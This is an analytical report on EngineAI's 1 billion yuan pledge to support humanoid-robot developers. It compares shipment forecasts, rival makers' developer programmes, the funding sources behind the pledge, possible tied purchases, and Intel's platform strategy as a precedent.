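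Zhao intends to start with patrols and inspections, where he sees several hundred thousand positions worldwide, and then move to heavy or dangerous industrial work. These parts of the market are growing, and a competitor doesn't gain much of a lead in them from university customers, such as Unitree's, or from stage shows. Zhao said there is plenty of demand, but EngineAI has too few engineers to serve it all, so it will open the robots' low-level movement control to outsiders.

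### Forecasts and actual sales

In June 2026, Morgan Stanley raised its forecast for Chinese humanoid shipments that year from 28,000 to 50,000, Zhang reported. The bank expected shipments to reach 446,000 in 2030 and the market to grow from $2 billion to $15 billion over the same period. These figures imply an average of about $40,000 per robot in 2026 and $34,000 in 2030, so the forecast growth depends on selling many more robots rather than on higher prices.

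If IDC's count for China is right, makers had shipped 19,000 robots by the end of June and needed to ship another 31,000 in the second half, about 60 percent more than in the first, to reach the forecast. That is quite possible, since IDC measured worldwide industry growth of over 400 percent in a year. Counterpoint also expects shipments of more than 50,000 in 2026, though worldwide.

Earlier forecasts were higher. In China Securities Journal's *2026人形机器人产业展望* (2026), published in January, the research institute GGII expected Chinese shipments of 62,500, while Xiong Rong, chief scientist of a humanoid innovation centre in Zhejiang, expected production of 100,000 to 200,000. Production can exceed shipments, but not by tens of thousands for long without a large build-up of unshipped robots.

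Makers' own targets are a mixed guide to how many robots they will ship. Unitree aimed for 10,000 to 20,000 humanoids in 2026, according to CnTechPost's *Unitree founder expects up to 20,000 humanoid robot shipments this year* (2026). It shipped 5,900 to 7,000 in the first half, so it is on course for at least the lower end. AgiBot expected to ship 40,000 to 50,000 but will very probably fall short. It shipped 9,700 in the first half, and its total production since its founding rose only from 15,000 in June to 20,000 in September.

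EngineAI's ambitions look hard to achieve even if Morgan Stanley's forecast is right. If shipments grow at a steady rate between the bank's 2026 and 2030 figures, they will reach about 86,000 in 2027 and 149,000 in 2028. To sell 30,000 robots in 2027 and 50,000 in 2028, EngineAI would need about a third of the Chinese market, roughly ten times its present share. If it kept its present 3 percent share, market growth would still raise its sales to about 13,000 of the 446,000 robots forecast for 2030. That is enough to interest developers but would leave most of its planned capacity idle.

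### What rivals open to developers

Tao reported that Unitree provides a Python interface for its G1 and H1 humanoids. Most AI researchers already work in Python, so they can connect their trained models to the robots with little extra programming. AgiBot has released data from real robots, including expert demonstrations and corrections that people made while a robot was operating. The corrections are especially useful because they show a model what to do when a grasp is already going wrong, which recordings of perfect grasps do not.

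| Maker | Open to developers | Humanoids shipped in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| EngineAI | SDK with two levels; models and data promised | about 400 |
| Unitree | Python interface for the G1 and H1 | more than 5,500 |
| AgiBot | Real-robot data with demonstrations and corrections | 5,168 |

Both rivals probably offer more than the items Tao chose, and even this short comparison suggests that free tools will not set EngineAI apart. Its two-level SDK may or may not be easier to use than Unitree's interface, but developers can try both, and more people own a Unitree G1 that could run their software. EngineAI has so far promised ten hours of data, and AgiBot has already published data of the same kind.

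EngineAI's movement model has one technical attraction for developers, who can reuse a movement skill on both the PM01 and the T800, according to Bohu Finance. A small team could develop an application on the cheaper PM01 and sell it for the larger T800, though it would still have to test the T800, which is heavier and does more damage when it falls. EngineAI's practical help is more distinctive than its software. A loaned robot, an engineer who answers questions and an introduction to a customer would help the five engineers more than another free toolkit.

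Larger robot makers could copy this help if it worked. AgiBot's revenue was nearly 2 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, and Unitree made a net profit of 387 million yuan in nine months. Matching EngineAI's pledge would cost either company about 200 million yuan a year over five years.

UBTECH has instead sought customers through a joint venture with C&D, a supply-chain and property company in Xiamen, which aims to sell at least 10,000 humanoids by 2030, according to Global Times' *Chinese robot upstart sets goal of selling at least 10,000 humanoid robots* (2026). C&D can use the robots in its own warehouses and properties and sell them to its existing business contacts. A partner like C&D brings customers from the start, which most of the start-ups and university groups in the Engine Plan can't do. EngineAI's nearest equivalents are Luxshare and any manufacturers that Henan Investment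 Group introduces.

### Partners who work with every maker

If a museum asks Flykor for a guide robot, Flykor can compare models from EngineAI, Unitree and AgiBot and recommend the one that suits the building and the budget. EngineAI might help Flykor develop the guide application on a T800, and Flykor might then sell a second version on a Unitree robot. EngineAI's support would still have improved one application for the T800, but it would not have given EngineAI a lead over Unitree.

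How easily Flykor can do this depends on which work it has to repeat. The museum's map, tour text and ticket system connection hardly depend on the robot, but a movement such as opening a door does, because another robot has different arms, joints and cameras. Jiao of UBTECH said that data from different machines differ too much for a model to move easily from one to another, and that makers should develop hardware and software together. Xu of JD was more hopeful, saying that some methods already allow training across different robots. JD is collecting data from several kinds of machine in the hope that any model will eventually run on any robot, Xu said.

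Cheng Hao, the founder of Booster Robotics, thought that hardware and software can't be separated yet but will be in the long run. If he is right, EngineAI's partners will find it somewhat hard to switch to another maker's robots now, at least if their applications rely on difficult movements, but switching will gradually get easier. An application for a guide robot that mostly walks and talks is already fairly easy to move.

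Common interfaces would speed this up because developers wouldn't have to learn a new set of commands for each robot. An application could send any robot the same command to walk to a point or report its battery level, and each maker's software would turn the walking command into joint movements for its own robot. AgiBot plans to work on shared technical interfaces and joint testing for humanoids with the OpenAtom Foundation, which supports open-source projects.

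With a common interface, the five engineers in the invented example could sell to owners of all three makers' robots. Based on 2025 shipments, that is about 11,000 machines instead of 400, so they would no longer lose most of their market by starting with EngineAI. A small maker therefore gains more new applications from a common interface than a large one does. AgiBot may support the idea because it could help write the standard to fit its own robots, or because it expects the whole market to grow faster.

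An interface standardises only the commands, so two robots may receive the same command to lift a 15-kilogram box and one may fall over. Joint testing could show developers which robots can carry out which commands, and it would give EngineAI a chance to prove the reliability it says it puts first. AgiBot's project is still a plan, and Tao does not mention EngineAI as a participant.

It would also affect what kind of company EngineAI can become. In August, Zhao predicted that a few platform giants like Apple and Microsoft would take most of the industry's profit, and said that any company hoping to join them must control both the robot's body and its brain. At the November conference, he said that he had wanted to build the "Apple of robots" ten years ago but would now rather work with developers and partners so that each industry gets its own robots, according to ITBear's *众擎举办全球开发者大会 聚焦人形机器人商用与场景落地*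 (2026). Common interfaces suit the November ambition much better. With them, EngineAI would gain applications it had not paid for, and dissatisfied customers could switch to another maker's robots and keep most of their software.

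## Whether the money is committed and independent of robot sales

Borrowed robots, engineers' time and investments all cost money, and EngineAI probably cannot pay for most of the 1 billion yuan itself. It raised $200 million in April 2026 and also has two plants to run. If it spent a tenth of that sum on partners every year for five years, it would use half the money and cover only about 680 million yuan of the pledge.

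So, judging by EngineAI's size, the outside funds would have to supply a large share, though nobody has published the split.

### What the funds have put up so far

Henan Investment Group does not appear to have commented publicly on the pledge, and the coverage quotes nobody from Oriza. No report has named a partner that has received money. This doesn't mean much yet, since a fund normally takes months to examine a start-up before investing.

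The closest thing to committed money is a fund for embodied AI that EngineAI helped set up in Henan before the pledge. The Securities Times reported on it on 20 July 2026, calling it the Henan Huirong Embodied AI Equity Investment Fund, but did not give its size. Six weeks later, Henan Daily reported that an embodied AI equity fund of 250 million yuan had completed its filing (备案), a step that private funds in China take after raising money and before they start buying stakes. Henan Daily did not name the fund, but it is probably the same one because the description and dates match closely.

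If the registered fund is part of the pledge, a quarter of the promised sum may already be in it, which is a much firmer commitment than a speech, but those 250 million yuan were not new when EngineAI announced the pledge in November. Zhao did not name the fund as part of the pledge, however, and EngineAI's share of it is not public. The fund may also prefer companies that make bearings or sensors to companies that write applications.

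Leju, a rival maker, has a similar fund with a clearer public record. In June, DoNews reported that Leju and three local investment bodies in Hefei had set up a 50 million yuan fund. It named all four contributors and the two that manage the money, neither of which is Leju. The managing partner in a limited partnership normally chooses the investments, so Leju cannot simply direct the fund to its own customers. The name of EngineAI's fund suggests that Huirong, Henan Investment Group's fund manager, is in charge of it, but the Securities Times did not confirm this.

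Henan could afford a large contribution. The province has set up an AI industry fund of 3 billion yuan, according to Henan Daily. Huirong also makes fairly large robotics investments of its own. In June it was the only investor in a round of more than 100 million yuan for Westlake Robotics, according to Gasgoo's *Henan State-Owned Capital Invests in a Humanoid Robotics Project from Westlake University* (2026). Ten such investments would equal the whole pledge. In October Huirong was again the only investor in a round for Noitom Robotics, according to Yicai's *诺亦腾机器人完成Pre-A+++轮融资* (2026).

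Both investments came before the pledge, so Huirong was already backing robot companies. The pledge helps partners only to the extent that it adds to what the funds would have spent anyway. Suppose, as a hypothetical, that Huirong had already planned to invest 400 million yuan in robotics over the next five years. If EngineAI then signed up the companies receiving that money as partners, it could report 400 million yuan of support even though none of them got more than they would have otherwise.

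However, Huirong's record suggests that it doesn't choose companies for EngineAI's benefit. It has backed Westlake Robotics, which has its own humanoid project and could become a competitor to EngineAI. A manager who backs several humanoid companies has less reason to fund a start-up only because it will buy T800s.

### How rival programmes compare

Less than two weeks before Zhao's speech, Yicai Global described programmes that three other robot makers had started for smaller companies.

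| Programme | Outside investor | Sum and period | Target | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EngineAI's pledge | Henan Investment Group, Oriza and others | at least 1 billion yuan, reportedly over five years | none published | none reported |
| AgiBot, Venture A | none named | no sum, three years | over 50 projects | over 20 companies backed |
| Unitree, Yuchuang | none named | several billion yuan of "cooperation", five years | over 200 companies | not given |
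| Unitree, Shanyu·Create | HongShan | not given | early-stage companies | not given |
| Galaxea AI, Xingtu | Cathay Capital | 1 billion yuan, five years | early-stage companies | not given |

AgiBot's program is the only one with a result to check. The company launched Venture A in August 2025 and planned to make 50 investments over three years. By mid-November 2026, about 42 percent of that time had passed and AgiBot had made a little over 20 investments, so it is about on schedule. The count doesn't show how much each company received or whether any has found customers.

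AgiBot has mostly backed companies that make things a robot maker needs, such as sensors, chips, hands, training data and AI models. One of them, Quanzhibo (泉智博) in Wuxi, makes joint modules, which combine the motor and gearbox that move a robot's limb. AgiBot bought shares in Quanzhibo in July and is also one of its customers, according to Liu Lishan of the technology outlet Zhidongxi (智东西). AgiBot therefore pays Quanzhibo for both shares and joints, and none of that money comes back to AgiBot as revenue from robot sales.

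Quanzhibo also shipped more than 140,000 modules in the first half of 2026 and sells to several competing makers. That is reassuring, though another of its named customers, Leju, is a shareholder too. EngineAI's partners would be buyers rather than suppliers, because an application company needs robots and may buy them from its investor.

Unitree's figure of several billion yuan is the largest and the hardest to interpret. Yicai Global described it as the likely value of cooperation with the companies in the Yuchuang programme, and cooperation can mean almost any business between two companies. It could include a start-up buying robots from Unitree, Unitree buying parts from the start-up, or the two making a joint sale to a third company, none of which would be an investment by Unitree.

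Unitree's newer initiative with HongShan, a large venture capital firm, is a greater threat to EngineAI's search for partners because it is explicitly about investment and includes robot applications. HongShan took part in 20 funding rounds for embodied AI companies in the first half of 2026, according to Yicai's *China's Embodied AI Financing Jumps Five Times to Nearly USD14 Billion*. A start-up it funds may also get introductions to many other investors.

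Galaxea AI's programme is the most similar to EngineAI's. It offers the same sum, apparently over the same period, and Cathay Capital was already a shareholder in Galaxea, as Henan Investment Group was in EngineAI. Galaxea also plans to provide technology and industry contacts. But Yicai Global wrote that Galaxea plans to "invest" the billion, whereas Zhao promised "support", a broader word that can include courses and loaned robots.

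The consumer robot brand Qiyuan has also promised 1 billion yuan over five years. Because three companies of different sizes chose the same round number, it seems more likely that they picked it for publicity than that each calculated what its partners would need.

### Less money for start-ups since the summer

EngineAI made its pledge after investment in the industry rose sharply. Chinese embodied AI companies raised 93.5 billion yuan ($13.8 billion) in 322 deals in the first half of 2026, Yicai reported in July, citing the data provider ITJuzi. That was about five times as much as a year earlier, and the average deal roughly doubled to 290 million yuan. Nineteen companies reached valuations above 10 billion yuan in 2026, compared with three in 2025.

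EngineAI's 1 billion yuan pledge is small compared with total investment in the sector, where investors were putting in that much every two days. AI² Robotics, a Shenzhen humanoid maker, raised more than 1 billion yuan in a single round in February, according to Caixin's *China’s AI² Robotics Raises Fresh Funds at Over 10 Billion Yuan Valuation* (2026).

But very little of the money may have gone to the kind of company Zhao wants to support. Yicai's analysis found that it was concentrated on AI models, the collection of training data and the ability to deliver products. A small team adapting a robot to one trade fits none of these especially well. Liu Yinghang of the advisory firm Scale Partners told Yicai that embodied AI would have only short-term commercial value if it stayed limited to demonstrations, marketing and research, and that the bubble would grow as valuations rose. If Liu is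 right, the sector lacked money for applications during the boom.

The boom had weakened by autumn. Yicai Global reported in November that the primary market, where companies sell new shares to investors before listing on an exchange, was cooling. Wang Han of Yaolin Capital, who had warned about investments tied to purchases, added that reviews of stock market listings had slowed and some companies' shares had become cheaper. Henan Daily reported that Unitree's share price had already halved after its August listing.

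Slower listings matter because a venture capital fund usually earns its money when a company lists or is bought. If that may take three years longer, the fund will pay less for the shares or not invest. A robot maker can wait longer because it may get better joints or a useful application from the start-up long before any listing. It can also offer the start-up robots and customers in addition to cash.

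This change makes raising money more expensive for a start-up. Suppose the five engineers with the parcel robot need 12 million yuan. They give up 10 percent of their company if an investor values it at 120 million yuan after the deal, but 20 percent if the valuation is 60 million. If nobody else has made an offer, they are also less able to refuse an unwelcome condition, such as having to order more robots than they need. The cooling therefore makes support from robot makers more useful to partners, and makes it easier for robot makers to require purchases in return.

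Larger makers benefit most because they have the cash to buy while prices are low. EngineAI is less financially secure. It raised its money in April, when investors were still generous, and that money has to last longer if its Hong Kong listing is delayed. A company that needs to save can cut help for partners sooner than it can stop paying its factory workers.

Henan's money may be steadier than a venture capital fund's, because a provincial investor also wants factories and jobs and so depends less on a quick listing. Huirong's October investment in Noitom suggests it was still willing to back a robotics company alone while others were becoming more careful. EngineAI therefore has good reason to rely on Henan, though doing so would leave the pledge dependent on one province's priorities.

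### Luxshare as investor and customer

Luxshare co-led EngineAI's April funding round with Huirong and is also testing the T800 robot in its Suzhou factory. This differs from a tied purchase, in which the maker gives a customer money to buy its products, because here the customer invested in the maker. If Luxshare also pays for the robots, EngineAI will receive that payment on top of the investment, without giving Luxshare any money back.

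Such an arrangement can work well. The Henan bus maker Yutong invested $200 million in the self-driving company WeRide in 2020, according to Henan Daily's *豫粤携手谋“未来”* (2026). The two have since combined Yutong's experience in building buses with WeRide's self-driving technology to develop a driverless minibus and two driverless street-cleaning vehicles, which are now in commercial use at some scale. Luxshare could help EngineAI in a similar way, because it knows what a robot must do in an electronics factory.

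Still, Luxshare's use of the T800 is weak evidence of what other manufacturers would pay for, because Luxshare is a shareholder and gains if EngineAI can show a working factory customer before it lists. Public reports don't include how many robots Luxshare uses, whether it bought them, or what it paid. No report describes a purchase commitment in the April round.

An order from a competing electronics manufacturer would be more convincing. So would a second order from Luxshare for another plant, if the company paid the normal price and published the savings from the first.

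### Henan's several interests

Henan Investment Group owns part of EngineAI, helped bring its production base to Zhengzhou and is supposed to help fund EngineAI's partners. At an event in Guangzhou in September, the group said it helps the companies it invests in find "people, money and orders" (找人、找钱、找订单) as they grow, and later helps them with suppliers and custom-built factories, Henan Daily reported. The group has invested in more than 1,000 projects.

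An order that a shareholder finds can be genuine. If the group introduces EngineAI to a mining machinery maker that needs inspection robots and pays for them from its own budget, everybody gains. An order is harder to judge if the same public owner is involved at each step. Suppose a Henan fund invests in a partner, the partner buys T800s made in Zhengzhou, and a state-owned factory in Henan buys the finished application. EngineAI would have revenue, the partner would have a customer, and the province would have a success to announce, but the sale would be weak evidence that a private company in Shanghai would pay for the same product.

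An outside fund does not profit directly when a partner buys a robot, but it may profit indirectly if it owns shares in the robot maker. Suppose a fund owns 5 percent of a maker and invests 100 million yuan in partners, which spend 40 million of it on the maker's robots. If investors value the maker at 20 times its yearly sales, the extra sales raise its value by 800 million yuan, and the fund's stake gains 40 million on paper.

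These numbers are invented, and nothing suggests that Henan Investment Group has invested with this in mind. The temptation also has limits. If the partners in the example fail, the fund loses its 100 million yuan, more than twice what it gained on the maker's shares, and that gain will disappear too if the sales don't continue. The fund still does best by choosing partners that succeed, but it has less reason than an unconnected investor to object when a partner buys too many robots.

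Some evidence links the investment to EngineAI's choice of location, but it is incomplete. According to Yu, EngineAI announced the April round and its plan to put its global production headquarters in Zhengzhou at the same time. Zeng and colleagues wrote that the Henan investors "promoted" (推动) the move, but neither they nor Yu called it a condition of the investment. Another company that the group backs, the speech-recognition firm Unisound, has a regional headquarters in the province.

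Robot makers also have other reasons to build in Henan. AgiBot opened a base near Zhengzhou in March with a planned output of 4,000 robots a year, and Henan Daily's report on it mentions a cooperation agreement with the city but no investment by the province. Zhao comes from Henan. The investors and EngineAI may well have discussed the plant and the shares together, but no published document shows what they agreed.

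None of this establishes that EngineAI's partners must be in a particular location. Such a requirement could be reasonable, since a province can fairly ask for something in return for its money, but a team of five in Shenzhen would want to know about it before spending months on an application.

### What Intel's example suggests

Companies that support outside developers hope to sell more of their own product as a result. Intel, which made the processors in most personal computers, was open about this. It wanted other companies to create software and devices that would give people a reason to buy new computers. *Platform Owner Entry and Innovation in Complementary Markets* (2007), by Annabelle Gawer and Rebecca Henderson, examines how Intel went about this.

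Gawer and Henderson found that Intel did not believe it had the skills to enter every market around its processors, so it needed outside companies to enter them. Those companies had good reason to hesitate, because once they had created a successful product, Intel could enter the same market and reduce their profits. Gawer and Henderson argue that Intel used its own organisation and procedures to make its promise of restraint believable. It separated the work of encouraging outside companies from the businesses meant to make money in those companies' markets.

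EngineAI's partners could have the same fear, especially those that work on inspection. Any shares EngineAI owns in them would give them some protection, and so would having an investment team with no sales targets and keeping their plans from EngineAI's product managers. Outside managers like Huirong could provide some of this separation, but only if they make the decisions themselves.

The comparison with Intel is limited because it rests on a study of one company. Intel's processors were also already in millions of computers, so a software company could earn money from them whether or not Intel helped. EngineAI can't offer partners a market like that, so they depend much more on its support, which gives it more power over the companies that accept.

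Intel's case is most useful for defining "independent of robot sales." It would be unrealistic to expect EngineAI to ignore sales. When Intel's support worked, the additional money came from people who bought computers to use the new software. EngineAI's pledge would work the same way if a warehouse bought T800s because a partner's application saved it money. In a tied purchase, by contrast, the investment pays for the additional sales.

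### What EngineAI and the funds could disclose

Although no report mentions a purchase requirement, EngineAI and the funds haven't published any rule against one, and some of the support would come from EngineAI's own investment arm, where a condition of this kind would be easiest to add. A few disclosures would settle most of the doubt:

- **Each contributor's share.** Henan Investment Group and Oriza could confirm their own sums, payment dates and any conditions. The statement should separate new money from the fund set up in July and from investments that they had already planned.
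- **Cash and help in kind.** EngineAI could report how much it has paid out and list lent robots, courses and engineering time separately, with the method it used to value them.
- **Who chooses the partners.** Applicants need to know who sits on the committee, whether EngineAI can overrule it, and whether a company that also develops for Unitree or AgiBot can receive money.
- **The investment contracts.** EngineAI doesn't have to publish every contract. It could publish a standard term which lets partners decide for themselves how many robots to buy, and from whom, and state whether they must open an office in Henan.
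- **The first investments.** The names and amounts would show whether the money reaches application companies or mostly parts makers. If an investor with no stake in EngineAI joined on the same terms, that would be a good sign, because it would gain nothing from EngineAI's robot sales.

EngineAI's listing may make some of this public. A Hong Kong prospectus must include audited accounts and the share of sales that goes to the five largest customers. It must also disclose whether any shareholder with more than 5 percent of the company has an interest in those customers. If a partner partly owned by Henan Investment Group became one of EngineAI's largest buyers, and the group held more than 5 percent of EngineAI, investors could see the connection.

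Smaller purchases would not show up there. Thirty partners could each use money from the pledge to buy ten T800s, at least 54 million yuan in total, without any of them being among the five largest customers. Readers would see that total only if EngineAI chose to report it separately from sales to customers that neither it nor its shareholders had funded. EngineAI could then also show how many of the unfunded customers had ordered again.
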